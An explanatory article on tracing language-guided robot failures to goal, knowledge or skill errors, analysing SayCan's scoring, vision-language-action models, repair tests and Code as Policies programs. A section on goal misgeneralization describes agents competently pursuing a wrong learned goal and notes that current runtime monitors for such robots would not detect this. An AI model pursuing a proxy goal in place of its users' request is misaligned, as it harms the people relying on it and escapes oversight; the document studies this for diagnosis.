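# Modular language-model planners and end-to-end robot policies: tracing a robot's failure to its goal

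## Goal, knowledge and skill errors in robots

Some robots follow instructions in ordinary language, such as a request to fetch or move an object with an arm. When such a robot fails, different faults can produce the same visible result. Failure attribution means assigning a failed episode to the component, or the kind of error, that caused it. How well an observer can do this depends on the robot's design. Some robots have separate parts that pass readable outputs to one another, while others use a single neural network to turn camera images and a sentence directly into movements.

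When someone asks a kitchen robot for a cola and it brings a lemonade, the error could have several causes. The robot may have misread the request and targeted lemonade from the start. It may have had the right target but mistaken the lemonade can for a cola. It may have detected no cola on the counter and chosen lemonade as a substitute. Or it may have reached for the cola, but the gripper slipped and closed on the lemonade next to it.

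The person holding the lemonade cannot tell which of these happened, but a few more trials would help. If the arm slipped, it heads for the cola until the last few centimetres, and moving the cans further apart should prevent the error. If the robot overlooked the cola, placing it at the front of the counter should be enough. If the robot mixed up two similar cans, the error should stop when the lemonade comes in a glass bottle. If it misread the request, it still goes to the lemonade after all of these changes. If the robot keeps a written plan, reading it could replace many of these trials, but not all, since a planner might also write "lemonade" because the object list it received had no cola on it.

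The misreading is a goal error, meaning that the system competently pursues something other than what the person asked for. Mistaking the can and overlooking the cola are both knowledge errors, in which the goal is right but a belief about objects, the scene or the effects of actions is wrong. ("Belief" here means only information the system stores or acts on.) The slip is a capability error, or skill error, because the goal and beliefs are right but the movement fails.

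The line between goal errors and knowledge errors is partly a matter of convention. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran two single-network systems, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated household tasks and sorted the failures by instruction. They counted a wrong object as a perception failure when the instruction named the object directly, and as a task misunderstanding when the instruction identified it by position, as in "the middle bowl". By that rule, a robot that took a can when asked for the milk had a perception failure, whatever happened inside the robot. Task misunderstandings made up 47% of the failing instructions for one system and 50% for the other, while perception failures made up 25% and 22% respectively. A different rule would shift those shares, and a single annotator assigned all the labels.

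Skill errors are easier to isolate. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored whether the gripper came close to the right object, whether it grasped that object, and whether the robot finished the task. Over 50 simulated tasks, a fine-tuned version of the policy π0 averaged 84.5%, 54.4% and 30.4% on these scores, so most of its failures came after the gripper had reached the right object. The first score, which they call intention, is loose because the gripper needs to be near the right object in only one frame. An arm asked for cola would qualify if it passed over the cola on its way to the lemonade. The score also doesn't distinguish misreading the request from misidentifying the object. When Fang and colleagues set an orange beside a carton of orange juice and asked for the juice, all the models they tested often disturbed the wrong object. They attribute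 this to language overriding vision, which is plausible, but the score shows only that another object moved.

### Two ways to build the robot

Both designs use the same few components. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write plans. A policy determines how a system acts in each situation, and a value function estimates how much reward the system can expect from a given state onward. Zhao (2025), *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, defines both similarly in its glossary. Engineers mainly train policies by behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to copy recorded expert demonstrations, or by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error from a reward signal.

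A modular stack separates the planner, perception and skills. The planner, usually a language model, turns "bring me a cola" into steps such as "find a cola" and "pick up the cola". The perception system identifies what is on the counter, and a skill, a short behaviour that the planner can call by name, moves the arm. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced SayCan, the standard example. Each SayCan skill consists of a policy, a value function and a short description in words. The team trained skills with both behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning. The cloned policies succeeded more often, but the team used the value functions from reinforcement learning. These estimate the probability that a given skill would succeed from the current state. SayCan combines this estimate, called the affordance value, with the language model's score for each skill.

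A vision-language-action model, or VLA, does the whole job in one network. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes a backbone that encodes the scene and the instruction together, and an action head that converts the result into motor commands. RT-1 sorted continuous movements into a fixed set of bins. RT-2 started as a model that had already learned from images and text on the internet, and was then trained to output actions as if they were words. OpenVLA is an open model in the same line, with seven billion parameters. Such a policy is end-to-end, meaning that it goes from sensor input to movement without having to produce a readable step in between, such as the word "cola".

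The survey's further claim that the competence of such a network "cannot be edited, audited, or recombined after training" is too strong. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) changed which task OpenVLA carried out by altering its internal activations, at least in one simulated scene. Still, an ordinary user of a VLA can observe only the arm's movement. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a report of experiments with a real UR5 arm, credits modular systems with interpretability and control, but notes that they usually handle only predefined tasks and need a lot of engineering for each new setting.

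### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The specific concern with goal errors comes from work on agents in simple video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a trained agent can fail in conditions unlike its training. In a capability generalization failure (called "capability misgeneralization" in some later writing), the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

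Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran quite skilfully to the end. It had learned something like "move right". Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem. Their conference slides also show a capability failure in the same game, produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

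Langosco and colleagues also give a formal criterion for goal misgeneralization. Let τ be the agent's trajectory, the record of its states and actions. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that trajectory averaged over agents that each pursue some reward function, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over fixed rules that have no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a gridworld small enough for the calculation, the probability that a trajectory came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for a trajectory towards the old goal position and 0.0674 for a trajectory in which the agent got stuck. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, which rules out using it on a robot arm.

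In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) drop the restriction to reinforcement learning and add the requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. A robot whose hand cannot close around a cola can would not qualify, however well it delivers lemonade. The system does not need an internal representation of a goal, as long as its behaviour amounts to doing some other task well.

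Neither definition exactly matches the three kinds of error. Langosco and colleagues roughly equate capabilities with understanding how the environment works, so a false belief about the effects of actions counts as a capability failure. A false belief about objects, however, can count as a goal failure. They remark that the CoinRun agent might not recognise the coin in an unfamiliar place, which in a robot would be a knowledge error.

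The distinction matters for safety because an agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but one that keeps them while pursuing a wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, although standing still would have scored about zero. The contrast is less clear for robots than for games, because an accident with a heavy arm can also be serious. But a gripper that smoothly delivers the wrong bottle from a medicine shelf gives none of the warning that fumbling would. Srivastava and Aqlan point out that runtime monitors for VLAs predict whether the robot will fail at the task in its instruction. These monitors were not designed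 to detect a robot doing a different task well.

### The repair test

The repair test checks whether a component caused a failure by replacing its output with a correct one, leaving the rest of the system unchanged, and running it again to see whether the failure disappears. This gives firmer evidence than labelling a finished episode, which is a guess about causes. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) worked out the procedure on a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists words for what the image contains, a language model composes candidate captions from the list, and a reranker picks the best. Paid online workers corrected the output of one part, the system ran on from the correction, and workers then judged the new caption. Fixes to the reranker improved the results by 27%, compared with 18% for the detector and 3% for the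 language model. The designers had expected the detector to be the best place for improvements.

In the cola example, the tester would first replace the planner's step with "pick up the cola", written by hand. If the robot brings a lemonade again, the tester would correct the object list next, and after that a person could drive the arm by remote control in place of the grasping skill.

The test assumes that people can read and replace the component's output, and that someone knows what the correct output would have been. The correct output is easy to identify in the cola example, but harder for a request like "Bring me something for my headache." The caption study often had to use a majority vote among workers in place of a known correct answer.

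Even where both assumptions hold, the verdict can mislead. Nushi and colleagues describe a caption that mentions a blender that is not in the photograph. The detector had proposed the word with low confidence, the language model had built an unlikely sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence, so the error cannot be attributed to any one part. Some repairs make the output worse. When a false "computer" was removed from the word list for a picture of a teddy bear in glasses, the language model assigned such a bear a low probability and produced a caption about a person. A repair can also succeed for the wrong reason. The instruction "pick up the can on the left" gets the robot its cola even if the real fault is a detector that confuses the labels. *CausalFlow* (2026), which applies a similar test to software agents built on language models, holds a step responsible if at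 least one of several proposed replacements turns failure into success. This rule is lenient enough to count repairs that succeed for the wrong reason.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue, again for software agents, that reading a transcript cannot separate a failure's cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. Someone has to restore the earlier state, change one thing and continue the run. In their tests, restored copies that matched the saved state exactly still diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at one setting for random tool failures and 20 of 24 at another, because the snapshot had left out the position of the random-number stream. Saving that position removed every divergence. Nobody can return a can on a real kitchen counter to its exact position, so a single successful rerun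 of a robot proves little.

In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the instruction is the only readable thing a person can correct. *RoboThink* (2026) reports that changing it does not reliably redirect a robot in the middle of the wrong task, because the policy can follow a new instruction only from familiar states. If someone says "the cola, please" and the arm keeps moving towards the lemonade, the goal may be wrong, or the network may never have learned to start from the arm's current position.

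### A misread request and a learned objective

The term "goal error" covers two different problems. A robot may misread a request, and rewording the request or correcting the target in the planner's output fixes this. Or training may have given the robot a persistent wrong objective. Suppose the requested can was nearest the tap in every demonstration, and the policy learned to fetch the can nearest the tap. Rewording the request would then change nothing, and the robot could appear obedient for months, as long as people kept their drinks in the usual place. The CoinRun agent has the second problem, since it received no instruction that it could have misread.

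Most robot papers measure only whether the robot misreads its instruction. They vary the sentence or the scene and count how often the arm goes to the right object, as Kwon and colleagues do with "the middle bowl" and Fang and colleagues do with their intention score. Some VLAs largely ignore the instruction, and Srivastava and Aqlan call it goal misgeneralization when OpenVLA carries out a task that the instruction forbids. But none of the instructions used to fine-tune that model contained a negation. A network with no lasting objective of its own would behave the same way if it had never learned what "not" does to a command.

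Testing which goal a policy has learned requires specifying a candidate goal first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) demonstrates such a test in simulated environments. The researchers first establish the policy's competence by checking that it performs well in levels where the true goal and the suspected proxy call for the same behaviour. They then score it on both goals in levels where the two call for different behaviour. The proxy score is never used in training. A high proxy score with a low true score suggests that the policy learned the proxy as its goal.

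In the kitchen example, the test would be to place the cola away from the tap, ask for it and for other drinks in many wordings, and count how often the robot still takes the can by the tap. If the robot is misreading the request, its errors should vary with the wording, whereas a robot that has learned to go for the can by the tap should keep taking it however the request is worded. Even a clear result would not rule out the possibility that the robot's goal is the cola but it mistakes whatever stands by the tap for cola.

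## SayCan's two scores and its division of failures

In SayCan, an observer can read two numbers for each candidate skill, the language model's score and the affordance value. The researchers who built the system, at Google and Everyday Robots, attributed 65% of the robot's errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance values. This division is less informative than it looks because the score and the affordance value each mix different kinds of error, and the researchers set several of the affordance values by hand.

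### How the robot chooses its next step

SayCan works from a fixed list of skills, each with a short label such as "find a coke can" or "pick up the coke can". *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* sets out the procedure as a loop. When someone asks for a coke, SayCan adds the request to a prompt containing 17 sample requests with their numbered plans, and ends the text where the robot's first step would go. The language model, Google's PaLM, does not write an answer of its own. It gives each label on the list a probability of coming next. A value function then gives each skill a probability of success from the current state, which it judges mainly from the camera image. SayCan multiplies the two:

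score = p(label | instruction, earlier steps) × p(success | state, label)

The robot runs the skill with the highest score, and SayCan appends that skill's label to the text as step 1. The loop repeats for each later step until "done" has the highest score.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and wants help. The language model may give "pick up the sponge" the highest probability, but if no sponge is in view, that skill has a low affordance value and "find a sponge" gets the higher combined score. Scoring a fixed list also rules out suggestions the robot can't carry out, such as calling a cleaner. But the robot can only choose from the list. If no label matches what the person wants, it runs whichever skill scores best, and a missing skill then looks like a bad plan. *Code as Policies* (2022), in which the language model writes a short program, criticises this dependence on fixed skills.

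To justify multiplying the two scores, the researchers assume that a skill that succeeds makes progress on the request with a probability equal to the language score, and that a skill that fails makes no progress. But a failed skill can make things worse. A bad grasp may knock over an open can, and the formula treats that failure the same as a grasp that misses the can entirely.

The loop also appends the label whether or not the skill worked. After a failed grasp, the text still lists "pick up the coke can" as a step, and the language model continues from there. The value functions receive a new image, so they could in principle lower the scores of skills that no longer make sense. However, the SayCan paper acknowledges that the system cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high value.

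Google Research's demonstration page for SayCan lists the highest-scoring skills at each step. For a person who has just worked out and wants a drink and a snack, "find a water" scores 1.00, "find an apple" 0.19 and the next three skills 0.00. The top skill scores exactly 1.00 at every step, so the scores are evidently relative to the top skill and not probabilities. They show which skill came second, but not whether the chosen skill was likely to work.

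### 101 requests in two kitchens

The researchers tested SayCan on 101 instructions in seven families. Some instructions asked for a single skill in everyday words, while others replaced a noun ("bring me a fruit") or a verb ("restock the rice chips"). Others spelled out every step, came from members of the public, or set long tasks with several objects. The 11 instructions in the "embodiment" family varied the robot's starting situation, for example by asking it to put a coke on the far counter when the can was already in its gripper. The other families had 15 instructions each.

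Three people judged each plan, meaning the sequence of skills the robot chose, and three people watched the robot carry it out. Two votes out of three counted as success. In the mock kitchen where the robot had trained, it planned correctly for 84% of the instructions and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%.

The gap between the planning and execution scores roughly shows how many failures came from the skills rather than the planner. In the mock kitchen, about 10 runs failed despite a correct plan. In the real kitchen, about 21 did, roughly as many as failed at the planning stage. Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected planning, so most of the extra failures came from the skills.

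The same pattern is stronger in the drawer tasks, which the researchers tested separately. The robot planned all of them correctly but completed only 33%. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* explains that opening drawers was too unreliable for the main evaluation, so results on the 101 instructions understate how often a robot using its full set of skills would fail after a good plan. A skill failure can also be a knowledge error inside the skill, not just a clumsy movement. Each learned skill processes its own camera images, so an arm that reaches for the wrong part of a drawer may have misjudged where the handle is.

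Of the 11 instructions in the embodiment family, SayCan planned 7 (64%) correctly with the affordance values and 2 (18%) without them. The language model has no access to the camera, so it cannot tell whether the can is on the table or already in the gripper. SayCan takes the scene into account only through the affordance values.

For the same reason, a low affordance value is ambiguous. The value of "pick up the apple" drops both when no apple is in view and when the apple is in a position where the arm usually fails. Someone who reads 0.1 in the log cannot tell whether the estimate reflects the scene or the arm's ability.

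### The 65/35 split

The researchers do not state how many errors the 65% and 35% refer to. The rates for the seven families imply 85 correct plans in the mock kitchen, which leaves 16 failures, but neither 10 nor 11 out of 16 rounds to 65%.

An earlier version of *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* gives the same split of failures, though its results were different. It used FLAN, another Google language model, and 30 of the 101 plans failed in the mock kitchen. The split may have been carried over from that version, since it would be a coincidence if a new language model removed nearly half of the failures and left the shares unchanged.

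Failures of the skills themselves seem to lie outside the split, because the two shares add up to 100% and the caption gives them directly after the planning success rate. So "35% affordance errors" refers to cases where a wrong estimate of what the robot could do led SayCan to choose the wrong skill, not to failures caused by the arm. Runs that failed after a correct plan would be additional.

The change of language model is better evidence than the division of failures because it resembles a repair test on one component. With PaLM in place of FLAN, correct plans in the mock kitchen rose from 70% to 84% and completed tasks from 61% to 74%. The embodiment family stayed at 64%, as would be expected if its failures came from the affordance side, and the researchers attributed most of them to wrong affordance values. The comparison is limited because PaLM is better than FLAN but imperfect, and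 other parts of the system may have changed between the two versions.

The researchers also came close to a repair test on the affordance side. To tune the prompt quickly, they built a text-only simulator that supplied affordance values consistent with the right answer, along with some distractors. With the full prompt, SayCan planned 88% of 50 instructions correctly. Because the simulator was built to supply correct affordance values, the failures on the other 12% must come from the language side or from the way SayCan combines the scores.

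With no sample plans in the prompt, the success rate in the simulator fell to 10%, or 52% if the researchers ignored a missing "done" at the end. Many of these failures were about when to stop, and a few sample plans prevented most of them. An error counted against the language model can therefore come from the prompt that the engineers wrote.

### Affordance values that engineers set by hand

The formula requires the probability that a skill would succeed. In practice, SayCan obtains this number differently for each type of skill, according to an appendix to *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*.

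| Skill | Affordance value | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | (v − 0.2) / 0.3, kept between 0 and 1 | v, the value network's output for the current state |
| Go to a place, or find an object | Close to 1 anywhere in a kitchen | Distance, on a scale of 0 to 100 metres |
| Put down an object | 1.0 | Nothing |
| Done | 0.1 | Nothing |

Only picking up an object has a learned value. Its formula uses hand-set limits of 0.2 and 0.5 because the network's raw outputs did not work directly as probabilities. A raw output of 0.2 or below becomes zero, so SayCan rejects the skill however well it fits the request. A raw output of 0.35 becomes 0.5, and anything from 0.5 upwards counts as certain success. If an engineer raised the lower limit to 0.3, the same raw output of 0.35 would become 0.25 instead of 0.5. The robot might then choose a different skill, although neither network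 had changed.

SayCan also uses one network to estimate success and another to move the arm. The value comes from a reinforcement-learning network trained largely in simulation. The grasp is performed by a behaviour-cloned network trained on 68,000 human demonstrations and 12,000 successful episodes that robots recorded autonomously. A low value may therefore be correct for the reinforcement-learning policy even though the cloned policy, which the robot is about to run, would succeed. The cloned policy also uses half-size images, while the value network needs full-size ones.

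The printed value formula for "go to" and "find" omits the robot's distance from its target, apparently by mistake. Presumably the value falls linearly from 1 at the target to 0 at 100 metres, so a counter five metres away would get 0.95. The researchers assumed that the robot already knew where each object was, so "find a pepsi" means driving to a stored position. If someone has moved the pepsi, the skill still has a high value and the robot drives to an empty counter. This is a knowledge error, but it comes from the stored map and can't be detected from either score.

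The constant for "put down" has a similar weakness. The researchers reasoned that the language model can infer from the text that placing comes after picking up. But the text lists every attempted step, including those that failed. After a failed grasp, it still contains "pick up the coke can", so "bring it to you" is likely to score well. "Put down the coke can" also has a value of 1.0, even though the gripper is empty. Elsewhere the paper describes this value as depending on the state of the gripper, which contradicts the constant. Even a gripper reading might not be enough if it shows only that the gripper is full. One of the embodiment instructions that failed with FLAN asked for the sponge on the close counter while the robot was holding a coke can, and such a reading would allow "put down the sponge".

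### One early stop, several possible causes

The SayCan paper reports that most failures on long tasks with FLAN happened because the robot stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. It attributes these failures to the language model, but a constructed example shows why that is uncertain.

Suppose someone asks for two sodas and the robot has delivered a coke. The language model gives "done" a probability of 0.60 and "find a pepsi" 0.08. "Done" has a constant affordance score of 0.1, so its combined score is 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.060. The pepsi is a few metres away, so "find a pepsi" has an affordance score of 0.95 and a combined score of 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.076, and the robot continues. If the constant were 0.15, "done" would score 0.090 and the robot would stop with one soda missing.

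In the version that stops, an observer could attribute the mistake to the language model, because 0.60 is far too high for "done" when half the order is outstanding. It would be equally reasonable to say that the constant of 0.15 is too high. A repair test does not distinguish between these explanations, because the robot continues if the language model's probability for "done" is reduced to 0.20 or if the constant is restored to 0.1.

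The constant sets how much higher the language model must score "done" than the next step for the robot to stop. If the next step has an affordance value of 0.95, the language score for "done" must be more than 9.5 times as high. If the next step is a difficult grasp worth 0.3, it need only be more than three times as high. The robot is therefore more likely to stop early when the value network underestimates the next skill, which makes that network a third possible cause of the failure. The mechanism worked as intended in one of the researchers' own examples, also a two-soda task, where the language model scored stopping higher after the first can but the affordance values kept the robot going.

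SayCan's log is still useful here. If it contains the scores of all candidates, an observer can change one score and recalculate the winner without moving the robot. This tests a repair with much less work than resetting a kitchen and running the task again, but it covers only the choice at that step. Someone would have to run the robot to find out whether it would then have brought the pepsi.

### Requests for caffeine and too many apples

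The language score measures how likely a label is to come next in the text. That likelihood depends on both what the person wants and facts about the objects, and SayCan does not separate the two. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* reports that the robot struggled with requests for caffeinated or sugary drinks. One instruction that failed with FLAN was to move something with caffeine from the table to the close counter.

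A wrong choice here could be a goal error, in which the language model treated the request as one for any drink. It could also be a knowledge error, in which the request for caffeine affected the scores but the model had wrong information about which drinks contain it. In both cases the log would show a high score beside the wrong drink.

A tester could add a list of the kitchen's caffeinated drinks to the prompt. If the robot then chose correctly, missing knowledge would be the more likely explanation, although the list would also draw attention to caffeine and might correct a misread request. A cleaner test would replace the request with "bring me a red bull", which requires no knowledge of ingredients. Success would rule out a problem with the skill or the drink's label, but it would not show how the system had interpreted "something with caffeine".

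A later variant of SayCan has the language model write out its interpretation of the request before it scores the skills. Google Research gives the example of a person who dislikes caffeinated soda and wants something else from the table. The model writes that the user wants a drink without caffeine and that the robot will bring the water bottle. If the model had written that the user wants a drink without caffeine and then named Red Bull, an observer would have good reason to suspect a knowledge error. Some interpretations are less informative. When the robot is asked to throw away a spilled orange soda, clean up and bring a replacement, the model writes that there are three tasks but doesn't name them.

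The language score also depends on things other than goals and facts about drinks. The researchers noticed that if the sample plans in the prompt mention one object too often, the scores shift towards that object. A robot whose examples were all about apples might bring an apple when someone asked for a snack. Changing the examples would show that the prompt caused this, though an observer could easily take it for a learned preference. A misspelled skill label, or "a" where "an" should be, also affects the scores.

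### What counts as success for the value function

The affordance values also depend on a judgement about goals. In training, a skill earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* reports that three raters saw a video of the robot and the instruction, and two of them had to agree that the robot had done what the instruction asked. Much of the value network's training took place in simulation, where something else presumably replaced the raters. The network therefore learned to predict success by a particular standard, which need not match what the person instructing the robot wants.

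If the robot lifts an open cola by the rim and tilts it, raters may well accept this as "pick up the coke can" because the can is in the gripper. The person who asked for the drink would disagree when the cola spilled on the floor. The value network could be highly accurate by the raters' standard and still give this grasp a high value. Raters could also mark episodes in which the robot collided with something or disturbed other objects, but the researchers excluded those episodes from training. The reward of 1 or 0 includes no penalty for such damage.

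An error that the 65/35 split would count under "affordance" could therefore resemble a goal error within one component, if the value accurately tracks the wrong criterion. It could equally be a misjudgement of where the can is. Replacing the value by hand could make the robot choose a different skill, but would not reveal why the original value was too high. To find out, a tester would need situations in which a grasp could meet the raters' standard but not the user's purpose, such as open and closed cans in the same position, and an independent record of which grasps spill.

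### Feedback after each skill

SayCan's text never records whether a skill worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) adds this information to the text, using the same kind of kitchen robot. A success detector compares the images from before and after each skill, and if the skill seems to have failed, the system writes "success: no" into the text. In another version, the planner also receives a list of the objects in view.

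The difference was largest when people deliberately disturbed the robot so that its skills failed. SayCan then completed none of the drawer tasks and none of the tasks that combined driving with handling objects. The version with success and object feedback completed 44.4% of the drawer tasks and 75% of the combined tasks. Across 120 evaluations, with and without disturbances, SayCan completed 30.8%, the version with only success feedback 48.7%, and the version with both kinds 60.4%.

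The new line in the text separates a bad choice of step from a good choice that the arm failed to carry out. If the log contains "pick up the coke" and then "success: no", an observer can check the arm's execution first. Part of the detector also produces something even more useful, an estimate of which of the robot's skills best explains the change between the two images. If the robot tried to pick up the coke and the best match is "pick up the lemonade", the arm probably took the wrong can rather than losing its grip. The planner receives only the verdict on success, but an engineer could save the full estimate.

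The detector is also a new source of error. If it misses a success, the robot repeats a skill that has already worked. If it reports a success that never happened, the robot carries on with an empty gripper and the log contains a false statement, whereas SayCan's log didn't record whether the skill had succeeded.

Retries also make the final success rate harder to interpret. If attempts are independent, a grasp that works half the time succeeds within three attempts in 87.5% of cases. The arm would look reliable if only finished tasks were counted, so an evaluation of this kind of robot should also count attempts.

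In the kitchen, a person provided the object list because Huang and colleagues wanted to measure the benefit of accurate information. The rise from 48.7% to 60.4% is therefore something like the result of a repair test on perception, with a human supplying the correct output. It does not show how well the robot would do with an automatic detector. In ten kitchen episodes, the detector ViLD failed to find 28% of the objects. Another detector, MDETR, missed fewer, but about 60% of its detections were wrong.

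The planner sometimes proposed skills for objects that were not in the scene, despite the feedback. The human-made list also made this failure unusually easy to trace. If the list is correct and the next step names an object that is not on it, the fault must lie after perception, most likely in the planner.

A smaller experiment with a tabletop robot arm shows why it may not be possible to assign each cause its own share of the errors. The robot had to finish a stack of three blocks, one of which was hidden at the start, while the researchers added random errors to the arm's movements. With one look at the scene and no further feedback, the robot succeeded in two of ten runs. Updating the object list alone raised this to four, as did only reporting whether each movement had worked. With both kinds of feedback, all ten runs succeeded.

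Either problem could ruin a run, and solving one often left the other in place. Each kind of feedback alone added 20 percentage points, while the two together added 80. The separate gains add up to only half of the combined improvement, evidently because some runs needed both kinds of feedback. For those runs, the claim that "65% of the errors came from the language model" is unclear unless the researchers say how they counted failures with two causes.

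### A third score for long-term payoff

SayCan chooses one step at a time, and neither of its two scores directly measures whether a step will help complete the whole task efficiently. *SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) adds a third score for this. A language model proposes actions ("Say"), one learned model estimates whether they are feasible ("Can"), and another estimates their long-term payoff ("Pay"). The system then searches for the best sequence of actions rather than only the best next step. Hazra and colleagues report that it outperforms other planning methods based on language models.

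A payoff estimate could expose the early stop in the two-soda example. Suppose SayCan multiplied its two scores by such an estimate and kept the constant of 0.15 for "done". If stopping with one soda delivered had a payoff of 0.2 and finding the pepsi had a payoff of 0.9, "done" would score 0.018 and "find a pepsi" about 0.068. The robot would continue, and the log would show that stopping had a low payoff even though the language model scored it highly. An observer could then distinguish an impossible step from one that is possible but does not help.

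The payoff model can be wrong too. If it had learned only from tasks with a single object, it might give stopping after the first delivery a payoff of 0.9. "Done" would then score 0.081, ahead of "find a pepsi" at 0.068, and the robot would stop. This would be close to a learned wrong objective, since the payoff model would favour delivering one object whatever the person asked for. The search may also cause a failure by discarding a good sequence before reaching the end of it. Tracing such a failure would require a log of the sequences the search rejected as well as the plan the robot followed.

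## Code as Policies and the robot program as a record of what went wrong

SayCan's language model can only choose among labels that engineers wrote in advance. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes a short Python program for each instruction. The program stores the names of the objects it searches for and the coordinates it computes, so an observer can check intermediate values that SayCan never produces. How well those values separate goal, knowledge and capability errors depends on which functions engineers provide and what those functions return.

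### From an instruction to a running program

The language model's prompt begins with import lines that name the functions available on this robot, such as `get_pos`, which returns an object's position, and `put_first_on_second`, which picks up one object and places it on another. Sample instructions follow, each written as a Python comment with suitable code underneath. The user's instruction goes at the end as one more comment, and the model continues the text with code. Liang and colleagues mostly used OpenAI's Codex, set to always choose the most likely continuation, so the same prompt should produce the same program.

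The functions fall into two groups. Perception functions call an object detector, a network that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. Control primitives move the robot. On the real tabletop, `put_first_on_second` lowers a suction gripper over the object until it touches something, turns on the suction, then lowers the gripper over the target and releases the object.

Before the program runs, the system rejects code that imports other software or contains certain risky commands. This protects the computer, but it doesn't check whether the robot will do the right thing. Python then runs the program with a list of permitted functions and an empty store where it records the program's variables. An engineer who saves that store has most of a failure log, although each pass of a loop overwrites the values from the previous pass.

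The model may also call a function that doesn't exist. The system finds such calls in the program and has the language model write each missing function from a separate prompt. If a new function calls another missing one, the system generates that one too before it moves on. In one of the 2022 examples, a request for blocks above a certain size needed a function to compute an object's area, which the model wrote using a provided function called `get_obj_bbox_xyxy`. The prompt did not explain what this provided function returns, but the model correctly inferred from the name that it returns two opposite corners of a box. A wrong guess would have been a knowledge error about the robot's own software, and it could have produced wrong areas without any error message.

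### A fault in each line

The illustrative program below combines functions and phrases from Liang and colleagues' examples. The table holds a blue block, a red bowl, and a yellow bowl with a green block in it.

```
objs = ['blue block', 'green block', 'red bowl', 'yellow bowl']
# put the sea-colored block in the empty bowl.
block_name = parse_obj('the sea-colored block')
bowl_name = parse_obj('the empty bowl')
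target_pos = get_pos(bowl_name)
put_first_on_second(block_name, target_pos)
```

`parse_obj` is also a language-model program, with its own prompt, and it turns a description into a name from the list. In a correct run, the first two lines of code after the comment store "blue block" and "red bowl", the third stores the red bowl's coordinates, say (0.30, 0.10) in metres, and the last moves the arm.

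| Inserted fault | Stored values | What the robot does | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes "sea-colored" to mean green | green block, red bowl, (0.30, 0.10) | Moves the green block to the red bowl | Set the block name to "blue block" |
| The model picks the full bowl | blue block, yellow bowl, the yellow bowl's position | Puts the blue block on the green one | Set the bowl name to "red bowl" |
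| The detector places the red bowl 10 cm too far right | blue block, red bowl, (0.40, 0.10) | Puts the blue block on the table | Enter the measured position |
| The suction fails | blue block, red bowl, (0.30, 0.10) | Makes the movement with an empty gripper | Attach the block to the gripper by hand |

The stored values narrow down the cause after a single run, but three of the four lines are less clear than the table suggests.

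The value "green block" shows which block the program targeted, but seas can be green, so only the person who gave the instruction can say whether this is an error. The value could also be "green block" because the blue block was missing from the object list, just as a planner might write "lemonade" if the cola was missing from its list. In the real tabletop demonstrations, people specified the object names in advance, so an observer would also need to see that list.

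The empty bowl is harder because no name on the list says which bowl is empty. `parse_obj` has to write code that looks at the scene, perhaps with a new function like this one:

```
def is_empty(bowl_name, block_names):
    bowl_pos = get_pos(bowl_name)
    return all(np.linalg.norm(get_pos(b) - bowl_pos) > 0.05
               for b in block_names)
```

This function counts a bowl as empty if every block is more than 5 cm from its centre. If the green block lies 6 cm from the centre of a wide yellow bowl, the function wrongly counts that bowl as empty. So "yellow bowl" in the record could result from a goal error (the model ignored the word "empty"), a perception error (the detector put the green block in the wrong place) or a geometry error (the 5 cm limit was too small for the bowl). The main program stores the same value in all three cases, so they can be distinguished only by checking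 the positions inside `is_empty`.

In the last line, the program passes the block's name to `put_first_on_second`, which looks up the block's position itself, so the program's variables don't hold that position. If the detector reports the wrong position for the blue block, the gripper comes down on bare table and all the stored values are still correct, as they are when the suction fails. An engineer could add a line that calls `get_pos(block_name)` first, but the primitive makes its own call to the detector and might get a different position. To be sure which position the arm used, the engineer would have to log it inside the primitive.

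`put_first_on_second` also returns no result in Liang and colleagues' examples. The program could get the block's position again after the move and compare it with the bowl's. If the block hasn't moved, the pick probably failed. However, this check uses the same detector, which may miss a small block at the bottom of a deep bowl.

Liang and colleagues write that many of their real-world failures could be attributed to inaccurate detections, though they give no count. They also found that their tabletop detector located blocks more reliably when given the word "square" instead of "block". A program could therefore have the right goal and a working camera, and still fail because of the word it sends to the detector. Changing only that word would test whether it caused the failure.

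### No estimate of what the robot can do

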